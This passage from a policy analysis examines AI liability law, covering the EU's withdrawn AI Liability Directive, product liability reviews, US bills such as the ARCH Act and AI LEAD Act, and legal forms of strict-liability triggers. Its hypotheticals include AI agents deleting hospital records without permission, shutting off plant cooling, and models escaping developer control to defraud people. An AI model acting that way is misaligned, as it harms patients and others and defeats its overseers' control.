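- whether those systems could harm the life, health or property of the general public
- how often AI systems caused accidents, especially to people who had not chosen the risk
- whether victims still went uncompensated despite the easier rules of proof

None of these had a threshold. The same report would have been due on the same date regardless of how many accidents occurred. The Commission could have proposed strict liability sooner, as it can at any time, but no number or event would have obliged it to. Article 5 had no equivalent to the AI Act's training-compute threshold, which singles out the most powerful general-purpose models.

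Staff planned to survey companies on how certain they felt about the law, study whether consumers trusted AI more, and compare victims' legal costs with the 2022 estimates. The results would have helped the Commission judge whether its first stage was working. But like many of the planned indicators, these did not measure danger, so they would not have shown how much risk remained when operators took reasonable care.

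The Commission's reasons for waiting would have made better triggers for the review than a date. It held back from strict liability in 2022 mainly because the relevant AI systems were not yet widely available. Legislators could, for example, have required the review to begin once autonomous delivery robots or drones were in commercial use in a stated number of cities. Article 5 instead set a fixed wait, regardless of when those machines arrived.

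### Withdrawal and the calls for revival

Legislators put the proposal aside while they finished the AI Act. In July 2024 the European Commission circulated an updated text, *AI Liability Directive* (2024), which still had two stages. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a running record of the file, Parliament's research service recommended a broader law that September, covering general-purpose AI and other software. It also discussed a mixture of fault-based and strict liability.

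Opponents thought even the first stage came too early. The Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski, who drafted an opinion for Parliament's internal market committee, called for its outright rejection. Critics said that more legislation would hurt business and that lawmakers should first see the full impact of the new Product Liability Directive, Agence Europe reported in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

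In February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive*. Two MEPs, Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat in charge of the file, and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, asked the Commission to include an updated version in its next package of digital laws, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*.

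Other members welcomed the withdrawal. On 20 May the internal market committee rejected the text by 32 votes to 15 and called it premature (Agence Europe, *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*). The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. In December the legal affairs committee, which had been responsible for the proposal, voted against challenging the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*). Victims who want to sue over a fault involving AI must therefore generally rely on national law (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

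The staged approach also had critics who wanted stricter rules. In July 2025 Parliament published *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study by the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini for its legal affairs committee. Bertolini recommended a separate strict liability regime for systems the AI Act classes as high-risk, according to the law firm Covington's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. Bertolini criticized the withdrawal because member states would probably adopt conflicting rules, but considered the original proposal worse than no law, according to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025).

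The question returned in the autumn of 2026, after several incidents involving AI agents. Some of the debate concerned harm that systems cause during testing, before they are sold (Jahangir, 2026, introduction to an interview with Benifei, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Members again asked the Commission to revive the directive, and the Commission defended its decision (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). By late October the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed with one another over new liability rules. One Green member remarked that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

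The incidents put strict liability back on the agenda within months, which Article 5 could not have done. If the directive had taken effect in early 2025, member states would still have been transposing it when the incidents occurred, and the review would have been more than five years away.

### Four decades of reviewing product liability

The EU had already tried review clauses in three articles of the 1985 Product Liability Directive, which set common rules for producers across the member states.

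Article 15 let member states remove the development risk defense, which frees a producer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. After ten years the Commission had to report on the defense's effects, and the Council then had to decide whether to abolish it. Article 16 let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, provided the cap was at least 70 million ecus, the currency unit that preceded the euro. This option was subject to the same review procedure. Article 21 required the Commission to report on the whole directive every five years and to propose changes if necessary.

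The ten-year date passed in 1995 with both the defense and the optional cap still in place. In 1999 the EU extended the directive to unprocessed farm products, which member states had been free to leave out, but it did so in response to the mad cow disease epidemic, not a scheduled report. The Commission did not propose a replacement for the directive until 2022, 37 years after its adoption.

Part of the explanation may be that the directive worked reasonably well. In the 2020 resolution, the European Parliament still described it as an effective way to compensate people for harm from defective products. But software had been on sale for decades by then, and lawyers were still unsure how far it counted as a product. That doubt is part of the problem in the robot case in the European Commission's impact assessment, because the family might have had no product liability claim against the company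 that wrote the vision software.

Directive 2024/2853, which replaces the 1985 law, now counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. The main exception is free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to transpose it. Earlier products stay under the 1985 law, so courts will apply both laws for years.

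The new directive also makes claims easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The directive keeps the development risk defense but narrows it. A producer that still controls its product through software updates cannot rely on the state of knowledge on the day of sale if the defect became discoverable later.

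In the hospital case, the patient would no longer have to argue that the agent was a product, though she would still have to establish a defect, with the help of those presumptions. Under the directive, a product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. This standard is closer to the consumer-expectations test that some American courts still use than to the risk-utility test. The hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of rebuilding its records, because only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for data used professionally.

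The Commission must evaluate the new directive by 9 December 2030 and then every five years. Members who wanted to see its full impact before passing any law on AI liability may therefore wait four years for the first official assessment. That evaluation will mainly cover producers. With the AI Liability Directive withdrawn, no EU law sets a date for deciding whether operators of AI systems should be strictly liable.

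### Why the review dates changed so little

Article 15 of the 1985 directive was the most demanding of these review clauses because it required a decision as well as a report. But the existing rule stayed in force if the Council did nothing, so a government that wanted to keep the development risk defense only had to withhold agreement to a change. The clause would have put more pressure on the Council if it had ended the defense in 1995 unless governments voted to keep it.

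The AI proposal failed at an earlier stage. Its review could begin only if Parliament and the Council accepted the new rules of proof, which drew many of the objections. When the Commission withdrew the directive, it also gave up the yearly national reports on how people harmed by AI fare in court, which would have been useful under any liability rule. A legislature that expects to reconsider strict liability would do better to start collecting such evidence under a separate law.

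Neither record includes a clause with a threshold, so they can't show that a firmer trigger would have worked better or that legislators would have passed one. The Commission chose a review partly because businesses opposed strict liability, and the proposal still failed. The same businesses would probably have resisted an automatic switch more strongly, unless the threshold was so high that they expected strict liability to rarely apply.

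## Which current laws and bills tie AI duties or liability to compute, capability or harm?

The European Commission's plan for AI liability contained no thresholds, but American laws and proposals contain many, such as 100 deaths, $1 billion of damage and 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Nearly all of these texts use thresholds to decide which companies or accidents a rule covers, and the rule itself stays the same over time. An evidence trigger would use a threshold to change the rule. Very few of these texts do that, and only the ones from California, New York and Illinois are law.

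### Strict liability for catastrophes

The model bill by Tsalidis, known as the ARCH Act, has no force until a state passes it. Under it, a frontier developer is strictly liable if its model causes any of four results:

- the death of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness in 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

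Deaths and injuries from all of one developer's models over any twelve months count together toward the threshold. In the hospital case, one patient's allergic reaction falls far below it, so she would have to prove negligence, as she does now. If the same agent injured 500 patients in different hospitals within a year, all of them, including her, could presumably claim under strict liability. She would have six years from discovering her injury to sue, so she could wait to see whether the total reached 500.

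Under this threshold, victims' families must prove that the developer was careless if an accident kills 99 people, but not if it kills 100. Lawyers would fight hard over whether the model caused the hundredth death. A catastrophe also would not tighten the rule for later, smaller accidents, even though it would be strong evidence that similar models remain dangerous. If another developer's model killed 20 people the next month, their families would still have to prove fault.

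The bill also has a compute test, covering only developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. This figure is in brackets, and each state can change it. The test applies to the developer, so a company that has done one such run would also be liable for catastrophes that its smaller models cause. The Future of Life Institute's summary instead applies the figure to the model.

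The capability test has much less effect. A frontier model must be able to work in at least two domains, such as language and planning, which any modern chatbot can do. It must also be capable of causing harm on the scale of the four results above. But victims can sue under the act only after a catastrophe, and a court that finds that a model caused 100 deaths has already established that the model was capable of causing them. The test might matter if an old model caused three of the 100 deaths caused by a developer's models, because the developer could argue that the old model could not have caused a catastrophe by itself.

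It might also matter because of a gap in the drafting. The bill declares the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity under the state's common law, and it leaves other common-law claims intact. According to the institute's summary, this label applies only when a model causes a catastrophe, but the bill's declaration has no such limit. The hospital patient could therefore ask a court to apply ordinary common-law strict liability to her single injury. The developer would reply that its model cannot cause a catastrophe and so isn't a frontier model. The court would then have to measure the model's capabilities, and the bill doesn't specify a method.

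The bill does not cap damages or require insurance. A developer with $2 billion in assets would leave most of a $20 billion loss unpaid, unless another frontier developer had helped build the model, in which case victims could claim the full amount from either company.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) draws on nuclear law to propose liability rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be strict and exclusive, meaning that only the developer would owe anything to the victims. It would also be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance.

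Trout's definition includes near misses, so it could cover much smaller accidents than the ARCH Act does. Suppose an AI agent shuts off the cooling at a chemical plant, and a worker is burned while restoring it minutes before the plant would have exploded. The ARCH Act would not apply to a single injury. Under Trout's scheme, the developer might owe the worker compensation regardless of fault, because the plant could easily have exploded. Someone would have to decide how close the plant came to exploding. Trout suggests possible criteria, such as the size of the loss, the type of technical failure and whether the event involved critical infrastructure, but sets no thresholds.

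Weil objects that a cap lets companies ignore any harm above it. Trout answers that a company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap well above those assets, combined with compulsory insurance, makes it pay for more of the harm. In the earlier example, strict liability alone did not stop a developer with $2 billion in assets from making a release worth $5 million to it, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $20 billion accident. If the developer had to insure itself up to a cap of $15 billion, an insurer charging only the expected loss would charge $15 million, and the developer would not release the model. Victims of any accident would receive $15 billion instead of $2 billion.

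The calculation assumes that the insurer knows the chance of an accident. Trout accepts that there will be too little accident data to know this, and expects insurers to pool their money, model the risks and inspect developers. Trout also argues that a cap far above about $200 billion would reduce developers' activity without making them more careful. That is a weak argument for a cap if Shavell is right that strict liability is valuable partly because it reduces dangerous activity.

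### Strict liability for what a system can do

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would have liability depend on a system's abilities, so that a developer knows before any accident which rule it faces. The proposal would impose strict liability on AI systems that combine three properties:

- **Autonomy:** the system can carry out tasks with many steps without much human oversight.
- **Generality:** it handles a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for.
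- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

A self-driving car has autonomy but little generality, so ordinary law would continue to apply to it. Ordinary law would also continue to apply to an expert chatbot that can only answer questions, and to a personal assistant that works alone on many tasks but below expert level. An agent that writes software, drafts contracts and manages a hospital's records at expert level, with nobody checking each step, would face strict liability.

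Aguirre calls the exceptions safe harbors. A developer could return to fault-based liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, is provably safe, has negligible expected harm, or used little enough compute. The compute limit would be at most a tenth of the 10²⁷ operations that Aguirre would allow anyone to use for training. Credible estimates would be enough for the compute exception. The others would require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, which a government agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve.

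If the hospital agent was built on a general model, its developer could not easily claim that it was narrow. The developer would have to limit the agent's independence, perhaps by requiring a person to approve every deletion, or persuade the auditor that serious accidents were extremely unlikely. Either step would have made the accident less likely, which is the effect Aguirre wants liability to have. He hopes companies will not build systems strong in all three properties until they can make them trustworthy.

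Under this arrangement, strict liability is the default, and the developer must produce the evidence for a milder rule. If nobody can tell how dangerous a system is, the developer remains strictly liable, whereas under an evidence trigger that starts with negligence, the developer would remain liable only for negligence. Supporters of early action will like that, but Ramakrishnan's objection still applies, because a useful system may stay off the market while its developer tries to prove that it isn't dangerous.

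More models would fall under strict liability as their abilities grew, without any change to the rule. Aguirre expects the rule to become milder once governments have written detailed safety regulations, when a developer that followed them could claim a safe harbor. American courts similarly adopted a milder rule for aircraft after federal safety rules had developed.

### Protection that ends above a threshold

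*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would start by giving developers more protection than they have now. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and conduct annual audits of developers. Developers that chose to join and earned a certificate would be immune from tort claims over harm others cause by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

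The main argument is an analogy to telephone fraud, where the victims can't sue the phone company even if a fraudster cheats thousands of people. Ball expects AI to become as basic to the economy as the telephone, and thinks that making developers liable for every misuse would in effect make them pay for a large share of human wrongdoing. The immunity would not cover a model that escaped from its developer's own offices and defrauded people, because the developer itself would be the user.

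Ball suggests legislators could limit the immunity to incidents with less than, say, $500 million of property damage, or to those below some number of deaths. Above that level, the court could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care and let victims try to prove otherwise, or the developer could lose the protection. A neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit, since the scheme is meant to avoid lawsuits.

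Suppose criminals use a certified developer's model to do $700 million of damage. Under the version of Ball's scheme that leaves the developer no protection, the victims could sue for negligence. They would also have to prove negligence under the ARCH Act, because the damage is below $1 billion. If the damage were $1.2 billion and the model caused it, the ARCH Act would make the developer strictly liable, while Ball's scheme would still go no further than ordinary tort law.

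Ball's scheme also contains something close to an evidence trigger. If a private body supervised a developer so badly that the developer's models caused a major harm, the commission could revoke the body's license. Every other company that the body had certified would then lose its immunity too. One company's accident could make the law stricter for its competitors, which is meant to discourage companies from choosing the most lenient body. But the commission would have to decide to revoke the license, and it might hesitate if many large companies depended on the same body.

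### State duties without strict liability

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The report calls transparency the right place to start because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, the first of the three, in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident or do over $1 billion of damage. A developer that breaks these rules faces fines of up to $1 million per violation, which only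 the state's attorney general can seek. The law does not make developers strictly liable to victims.

From the start of 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. This review is like the one the European Commission proposed, but it happens much more often. It concerns which companies the law covers, and nobody has to consider whether those companies should face a stricter kind of liability, even if incident reports become alarming.

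Those reports may still help victims under existing law. If a developer told the state in March that its agent had deleted files without permission, and then released the same agent to hospitals in April, a patient harmed by the agent would have good evidence that the developer was careless.

### Bills on liability in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 US Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, has no threshold for compute, capability or harm, so it would apply to a spam filter as well as a frontier model. A victim could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be strictly liable for such a defect even if it had taken "all possible care".

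The bill normally requires anyone alleging a defective design to show that a reasonable alternative existed, but a cross-reference links this requirement to the claim for careless design, not to the claim for strict liability. The hospital patient could therefore argue that she need not describe a safer agent if she relies on strict liability. If courts agreed, the bill would be considerably stricter than product liability law in many states. Otherwise, she would have to show that the developer could have built something safer.

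The hospital would benefit more clearly. The bill counts financial injury as harm, so the hospital could claim the cost of rebuilding its records. Contract terms that unreasonably limit the developer's liability would also be unenforceable.

Other laws could also make the AI LEAD Act stricter, because it treats a product's design as defective if the product violates an applicable safety law or regulation aimed at the risk in question. If regulators later required agents to ask for confirmation before mass deletions, the patient could establish a defect by showing that this agent didn't ask. The bill also lets states adopt stronger protections, so a state could add an evidence trigger.

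Two newer proposals respond to the spread of AI agents. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of agents liable for hacking under both civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Liability under this bill depends on the type of act, whatever the agent's abilities or the size of the loss. On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

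### Proposals to block dangerous models

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that three senators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, discussed a bill for models with the most advanced capabilities. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models before anyone is hurt, subject to a challenge in federal court.

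The senators called the developers' obligation a duty of care, a term from negligence law. In a negligence suit, the victim bears the burden of proof, but the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

In early September, congressional sources said this was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29.

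Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) summarizes an October Politico report that the AI company Anthropic had given lawmakers its own draft bill. The bill would let the government seek to block a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The casualty and damage thresholds match those in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

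Independent evaluators would test the models. Developers could pay them, but the terms could not depend on the result. An evaluator that found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal court to halt the model. Critics said the draft let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable.

Anthropic's proposal comes closest of these to having the four parts of an evidence trigger. The evaluator's finding is the signal, the danger to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property is the threshold, and the department and the judge make the decision. The consequence is a suspension of one model, but a legislature could use the same procedure to make the developer strictly liable instead. The legislature would probably want to drop the word "imminent", because a court could find that a risk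 was foreseeable but not yet imminent. For example, a model might be able to help design a dangerous virus for years before anyone tried to use it that way.

### A three-year limit on state laws

A federal proposal could stop states from experimenting with such rules for three years. In June 2026 Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states during that period from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would also require independent safety audits and incident reports, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*.

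A state that had passed the ARCH Act might then be unable to enforce it, because the act declares the development of frontier models abnormally dangerous. The limit would expire after three years, whatever had happened in the meantime, and states could legislate again.

The draft met immediate opposition. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy refused to support it in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026). Many observers thought the draft was unlikely to pass the House or even leave committee, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

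None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. The next Congress is more eager to regulate AI, but its bills will need to survive a presidential veto, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Almost none of the current bills would make liability stricter as evidence of danger accumulates, so sponsors who reintroduce them could add a trigger that does.

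| Text | Status in December 2026 | What the stricter rule is and what sets it off | Does the rule tighten over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Model bill | Strict liability after a catastrophe, for developers above a compute threshold | No |
| Trout | Scholar's proposal | Strict, exclusive and capped liability after a catastrophe or near miss | No |
| Aguirre | Scholar's proposal | Strict liability for systems strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence | No, but safety evidence can relax it |
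| Ball | Scholar's proposal | Loss of immunity above a set level of harm, or when an auditor loses its license | Partly: one major harm can end the immunity of several companies |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Law | Transparency and reporting duties for frontier developers, set in California by compute and revenue | No, but California reviews its definitions every year |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill | Strict liability for defects in any AI system | Only if other laws add safety rules |
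| Hawley–Murphy bill | Senate bill | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents | None reported |
| CLAIM Act | Draft | Easier lawsuits when agents harm third parties | None reported |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Disclosure and audits for large developers | No, but the limit on state laws ends after three years |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill | Talks stalled in September | Duty of care and possible blocking of the most capable models | None reported |
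| Anthropic draft | Reported draft | Court order against a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | None reported |

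## What legal forms can a trigger take, and who may decide that it has been met?

A sponsor who wanted to add a trigger to one of the American bills could choose among five legal forms, which differ most in what happens if nobody acts. Suppose a state applies negligence to AI agents today, and its legislators think strict liability may become necessary.

| Form | How it would work | If nobody acts |
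|---|---|---|
| Review clause | A state agency must report by 2030 on whether to adopt strict liability | Negligence continues |
| Sunset on the lenient rule | Negligence applies until the end of 2030 and strict liability after that, unless the legislature renews the negligence rule | Strict liability begins |
| Designation | An agency may declare that a type of agent falls under strict liability | Negligence continues |
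| Automatic trigger | Strict liability begins once someone establishes a stated fact | Strict liability begins if the fact is established, and otherwise negligence continues |
| Escalation by courts | Judges decide that running such agents is abnormally dangerous | Negligence continues until an injured person sues and wins on this point |

A sunset makes liability stricter only if the legislature has already written the rule that takes effect afterward. If a state just let an immunity expire, victims would return to ordinary tort law, which is mostly negligence. Expiry dates can also cut off evidence. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would lift its limit on state laws after three years, but the powers of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would end at the same time, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Developers would send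 their audits to that center, which would also run the incident reporting system, so the reports could stop just as states became free to legislate again.

Even with an automatic trigger, someone must establish that its condition has been met. If the clause names nobody, trial courts will have to decide this in each lawsuit, and one jury may count three serious incidents where another counts two. Naming an agency gives developers a single answer, but the agency can keep negligence in place by never finishing its investigations. A legislature could prevent that by providing that every reported incident counts unless the agency rejects it within, say, 60 days.

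### Why the default matters more than the review date

Suppose the state's house, senate and governor must all agree before the law changes, and each has a 60 percent chance of favoring strict liability. If their views are independent, a review clause leads to strict liability 22 percent of the time, because all three must favor it. Under a sunset, strict liability begins unless all three favor keeping negligence. That happens 6 percent of the time, so the chance of strict liability is 94 percent. Real politicians influence one another, which narrows the gap, but anyone who prefers the default and can block a new law still has an advantage, whether the review is in 2030 or 2028.

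The EU's experience shows that a review clause can achieve little by itself. The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) examined reviews that four European Commission departments carried out between 2013 and 2016. The Commission missed the legal deadline for 69 of 85 reviews, and the average delay was just over a year. Two-thirds of the 80 finished reviews reported weaknesses in their data. Parliament reacted directly within six months to only 17 of 77 reports, and the Council to 27, though both could also use the reports later or in other ways.

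In November 2013 a European Commission review acknowledged that laboratory tests might understate how much cars pollute on the road. Nothing in the law obliged anyone to act on this warning, and the Commission did not take it into account in the analysis it published two months later for a new law on vehicle emissions. The problem proved real in September 2015, when American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed cars to cheat in emissions tests (the "Dieselgate" scandal).

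Better evidence might not have been enough. *The (non-)use of ex post legislative evaluations by the European Commission* compared three high-quality evaluations from a set of 313. The Commission followed all the main recommendations on seeds and plants, most of those on consumer protection and none of those on animal welfare. It left the animal welfare findings unused because the subject was a low priority and it wanted to propose fewer laws. Political opposition did not explain the difference between the three cases. Three cases from one department are weak evidence, but a report on AI liability could easily go unused too.

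A lack of evidence also helps keep the existing rule in place. In one of its regular reports on the 1985 Product Liability Directive, the Commission found the available information "not sufficiently fact-based" and said it was "premature" to propose changes, according to the legislative tracker Parltrack. In 2018 the Commission still considered the directive adequate, as the law firm CMS reported in *EU Product Liability Directive still an adequate tool*.

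The evidence on sunset clauses is more mixed. Most of the temporary Israeli laws described in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) expired, contrary to what scholars had assumed. But the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) warns that sunset clauses often fail to end emergency laws. Both can be true if legislators renew the laws that powerful groups want to keep. AI developers would have a strong reason to lobby legislators to renew a negligence rule.

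Texas has put its state agencies under sunset review since 1977. According to the Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, 603 reviews have led legislators to abolish 96 agencies and programs, or about one for every six reviews. Of these, 42 were abolished outright and 54 had their work transferred or merged. The threat of expiry seems to have had a wider effect, since legislators have enacted 80 percent of the commission's recommendations since 2001. These are the commission's own figures, and it may avoid recommending what legislators will reject. Sunset laws had less success in other states, several of which repealed or softened them. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* concludes that sunsets bring only marginal gains when nobody expects an agency to close.

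Congress told the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to issue rules for hazardous-waste disposal sites by April 1978, but attached no consequence to missing the date. The agency missed it and was sued. The judge moved the deadline to December 1979, then to the fall of 1980, and was still dealing with the matter in 1981 (*State of Ill. v. Gorsuch*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1981).

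In 1984 Congress added provisions to hazardous waste law that lawyers called hammers. *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984* explains that if the EPA missed certain deadlines, strict rules that Congress had already written would take effect. The deadline for the rule on businesses that produced small quantities of waste was March 31, 1986, and the EPA published it in the Federal Register on March 24. One rule issued on time is weak evidence that hammers make agencies meet deadlines, but this hammer gave businesses that disliked Congress's version a reason to want the EPA to finish its own.

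A hammer provision for AI could start strict liability in 2030 unless an agency had certified, under criteria in the statute, that serious accidents remained rare. A slow agency could then trigger strict liability even if serious accidents were still rare. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that bills with sunsets are more likely to pass. That advantage may not apply to a sunset that ends in strict liability, because opponents would be voting for the rule they want to avoid.

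### Who may decide under the US Constitution?

Supreme Court precedent favors federal triggers, though a developer might argue that they let officials make law, a power the Constitution gives only to Congress. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Court upheld an 1890 tariff law that told the president to suspend duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and some other goods from countries that charged unreasonable duties on American products. The Court called the ban on delegating legislative power "universally recognized" (quoted in Whittingham, *Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine*), but it allowed the law because Congress had chosen the consequence and the president only had to determine whether the condition was met.

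In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president adjust tariffs to offset differences between production costs at home and abroad. It held that Congress may leave such decisions to officials if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) applied that test to a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. Telecommunications companies pay into it at a rate that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets every quarter. The challengers argued that Congress had to set a numerical cap on the amount. The justices held, six to three, that Congress needed only to make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that a numerical cap could be too high to constrain the agency much, as in a law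 allowing it to collect up to $5 trillion.

Congress could let an agency impose strict liability when it finds that a type of AI remains highly dangerous despite reasonable care, even without a numerical threshold. But the Supreme Court expects Congress to give more guidance when a decision affects the whole economy. A clause that depends on three confirmed deaths in a year would be safer, since the agency would decide only whether the deaths had occurred. The Court has struck down statutes for excessive delegation only twice, both times in 1935, as the *Harvard Law Review* notes in its comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Even then, the Court accepted that Congress may leave the "determination of facts" to others.

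The choice of agency matters too. Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but wrote that giving such power to independent agencies, whose heads the president cannot freely dismiss, raises substantial constitutional questions. The Commerce Department would therefore be a safer choice than an independent AI commission. Kavanaugh also noted that courts presume Congress has not given an agency authority over a major economic decision unless the statute clearly says so. A vague instruction to keep AI safe would therefore not authorize an agency to impose strict liability.

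Private companies can supply evidence for a trigger, but they can't make the final decision on whether it has been met. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of the industry. In 1940 it approved a revised scheme in which producers made proposals and a government agency decided. In the 2025 case, FCC v. Consumers' Research, a private company estimated the Universal Service Fund's costs and revenues. The FCC reviewed the estimates and published a rate, which counted as approved unless the agency changed it within 14 days.

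An independent evaluator's finding about an AI model could probably set off a trigger in the same way, if officials reviewed it and could reject it. Counting incident reports because officials had not responded to them within 60 days would be riskier, since officials might never have read them.

The federal ban on delegation does not apply to state legislatures, which make most tort law. State constitutions have their own versions, and some state courts enforce them more strictly, so courts might uphold a clause in one state and strike down the same clause in another.

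### Could the European Commission switch the rule?

Under Article 290 of the EU's main treaty, as reproduced by the think tank cep, EU legislators can let the Commission amend a law by delegated act, but only its "non-essential elements". A delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. Parliament's 2020 plan would have used this procedure to add AI systems to the strict liability list.

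The European Court of Justice's *Case C-355/10* (2012) shows where the limit on delegation might lie. The Council had adopted rules on guarding the EU's sea borders without the full legislative process, and Parliament challenged them. The rules let guards stop, board, search and seize ships. The Court annulled them because giving guards such powers "entails political choices" that belong to the legislature, as the blog Migrants at Sea reports. The case arose under an older procedure, but Chamon (2013) considers it vital for Article 290, which also depends on separating essential from non-essential elements.

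The choice between fault-based and strict liability is also political, since it determines who bears the cost of accidents that careful companies cause. The Commission almost certainly couldn't add strict liability to a law that provided only for fault. If Parliament and the Council had already written the strict rule, its defenses and the criteria for applying it, the Commission's adding delivery robots to a list would look much more like a detail. The AI Act already lets the Commission extend the Act's list of high-risk uses by delegated act.

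An automatic trigger would leave the Commission even less to decide, because the legislators would enact both liability rules and the Commission would only confirm that accidents had reached the stated number. Article 5 of the withdrawn AI Liability Directive avoided the problem by leaving strict liability to a future law.

### How lawsuits can delay a trigger

A developer could challenge an American agency's finding by arguing that the agency misread the statute or had no reasonable basis for its facts. Since 2024, federal judges have interpreted statutes without deferring to the agency's reading, but they still give agencies more latitude on facts. A legislature can therefore leave less room for litigation by defining "serious incident" precisely and having the agency count the incidents that meet the definition.

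In the FCC case, three and a half years passed between the agency setting the disputed rate in December 2021 and the Supreme Court ruling in June 2025. In between, a panel of appeals judges upheld the scheme and the full appeals court struck it down. The challengers still had to pay the charge during the lawsuit. If a judge had suspended a finding that an AI trigger had been met for that long, several generations of models might have been released and replaced under the old rule. A statute can keep the finding in force during a challenge, though a judge might still suspend it if the challenge looked strong.

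People who want stricter liability may also need to sue if an agency ignores evidence that the threshold has been met. Designation is weak here because courts rarely order an agency to use a power that it "may" use. Courts can enforce a duty to confirm a stated fact by a stated date, but the hazardous-waste case shows that an agency can miss even a plain deadline by years. A legislature could let injured people prove the fact themselves if the agency misses its deadline. The hospital patient could then present evidence of the three incidents in her own lawsuit, though different courts might reach different conclusions.

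### Which date decides the rule?

Suppose a developer releases a hospital agent in year 1, and the trigger is met in year 3. In year 4 the agent deletes a patient's allergy record and she is injured. Another patient suffered the same injury in year 2. Both sue in year 5.

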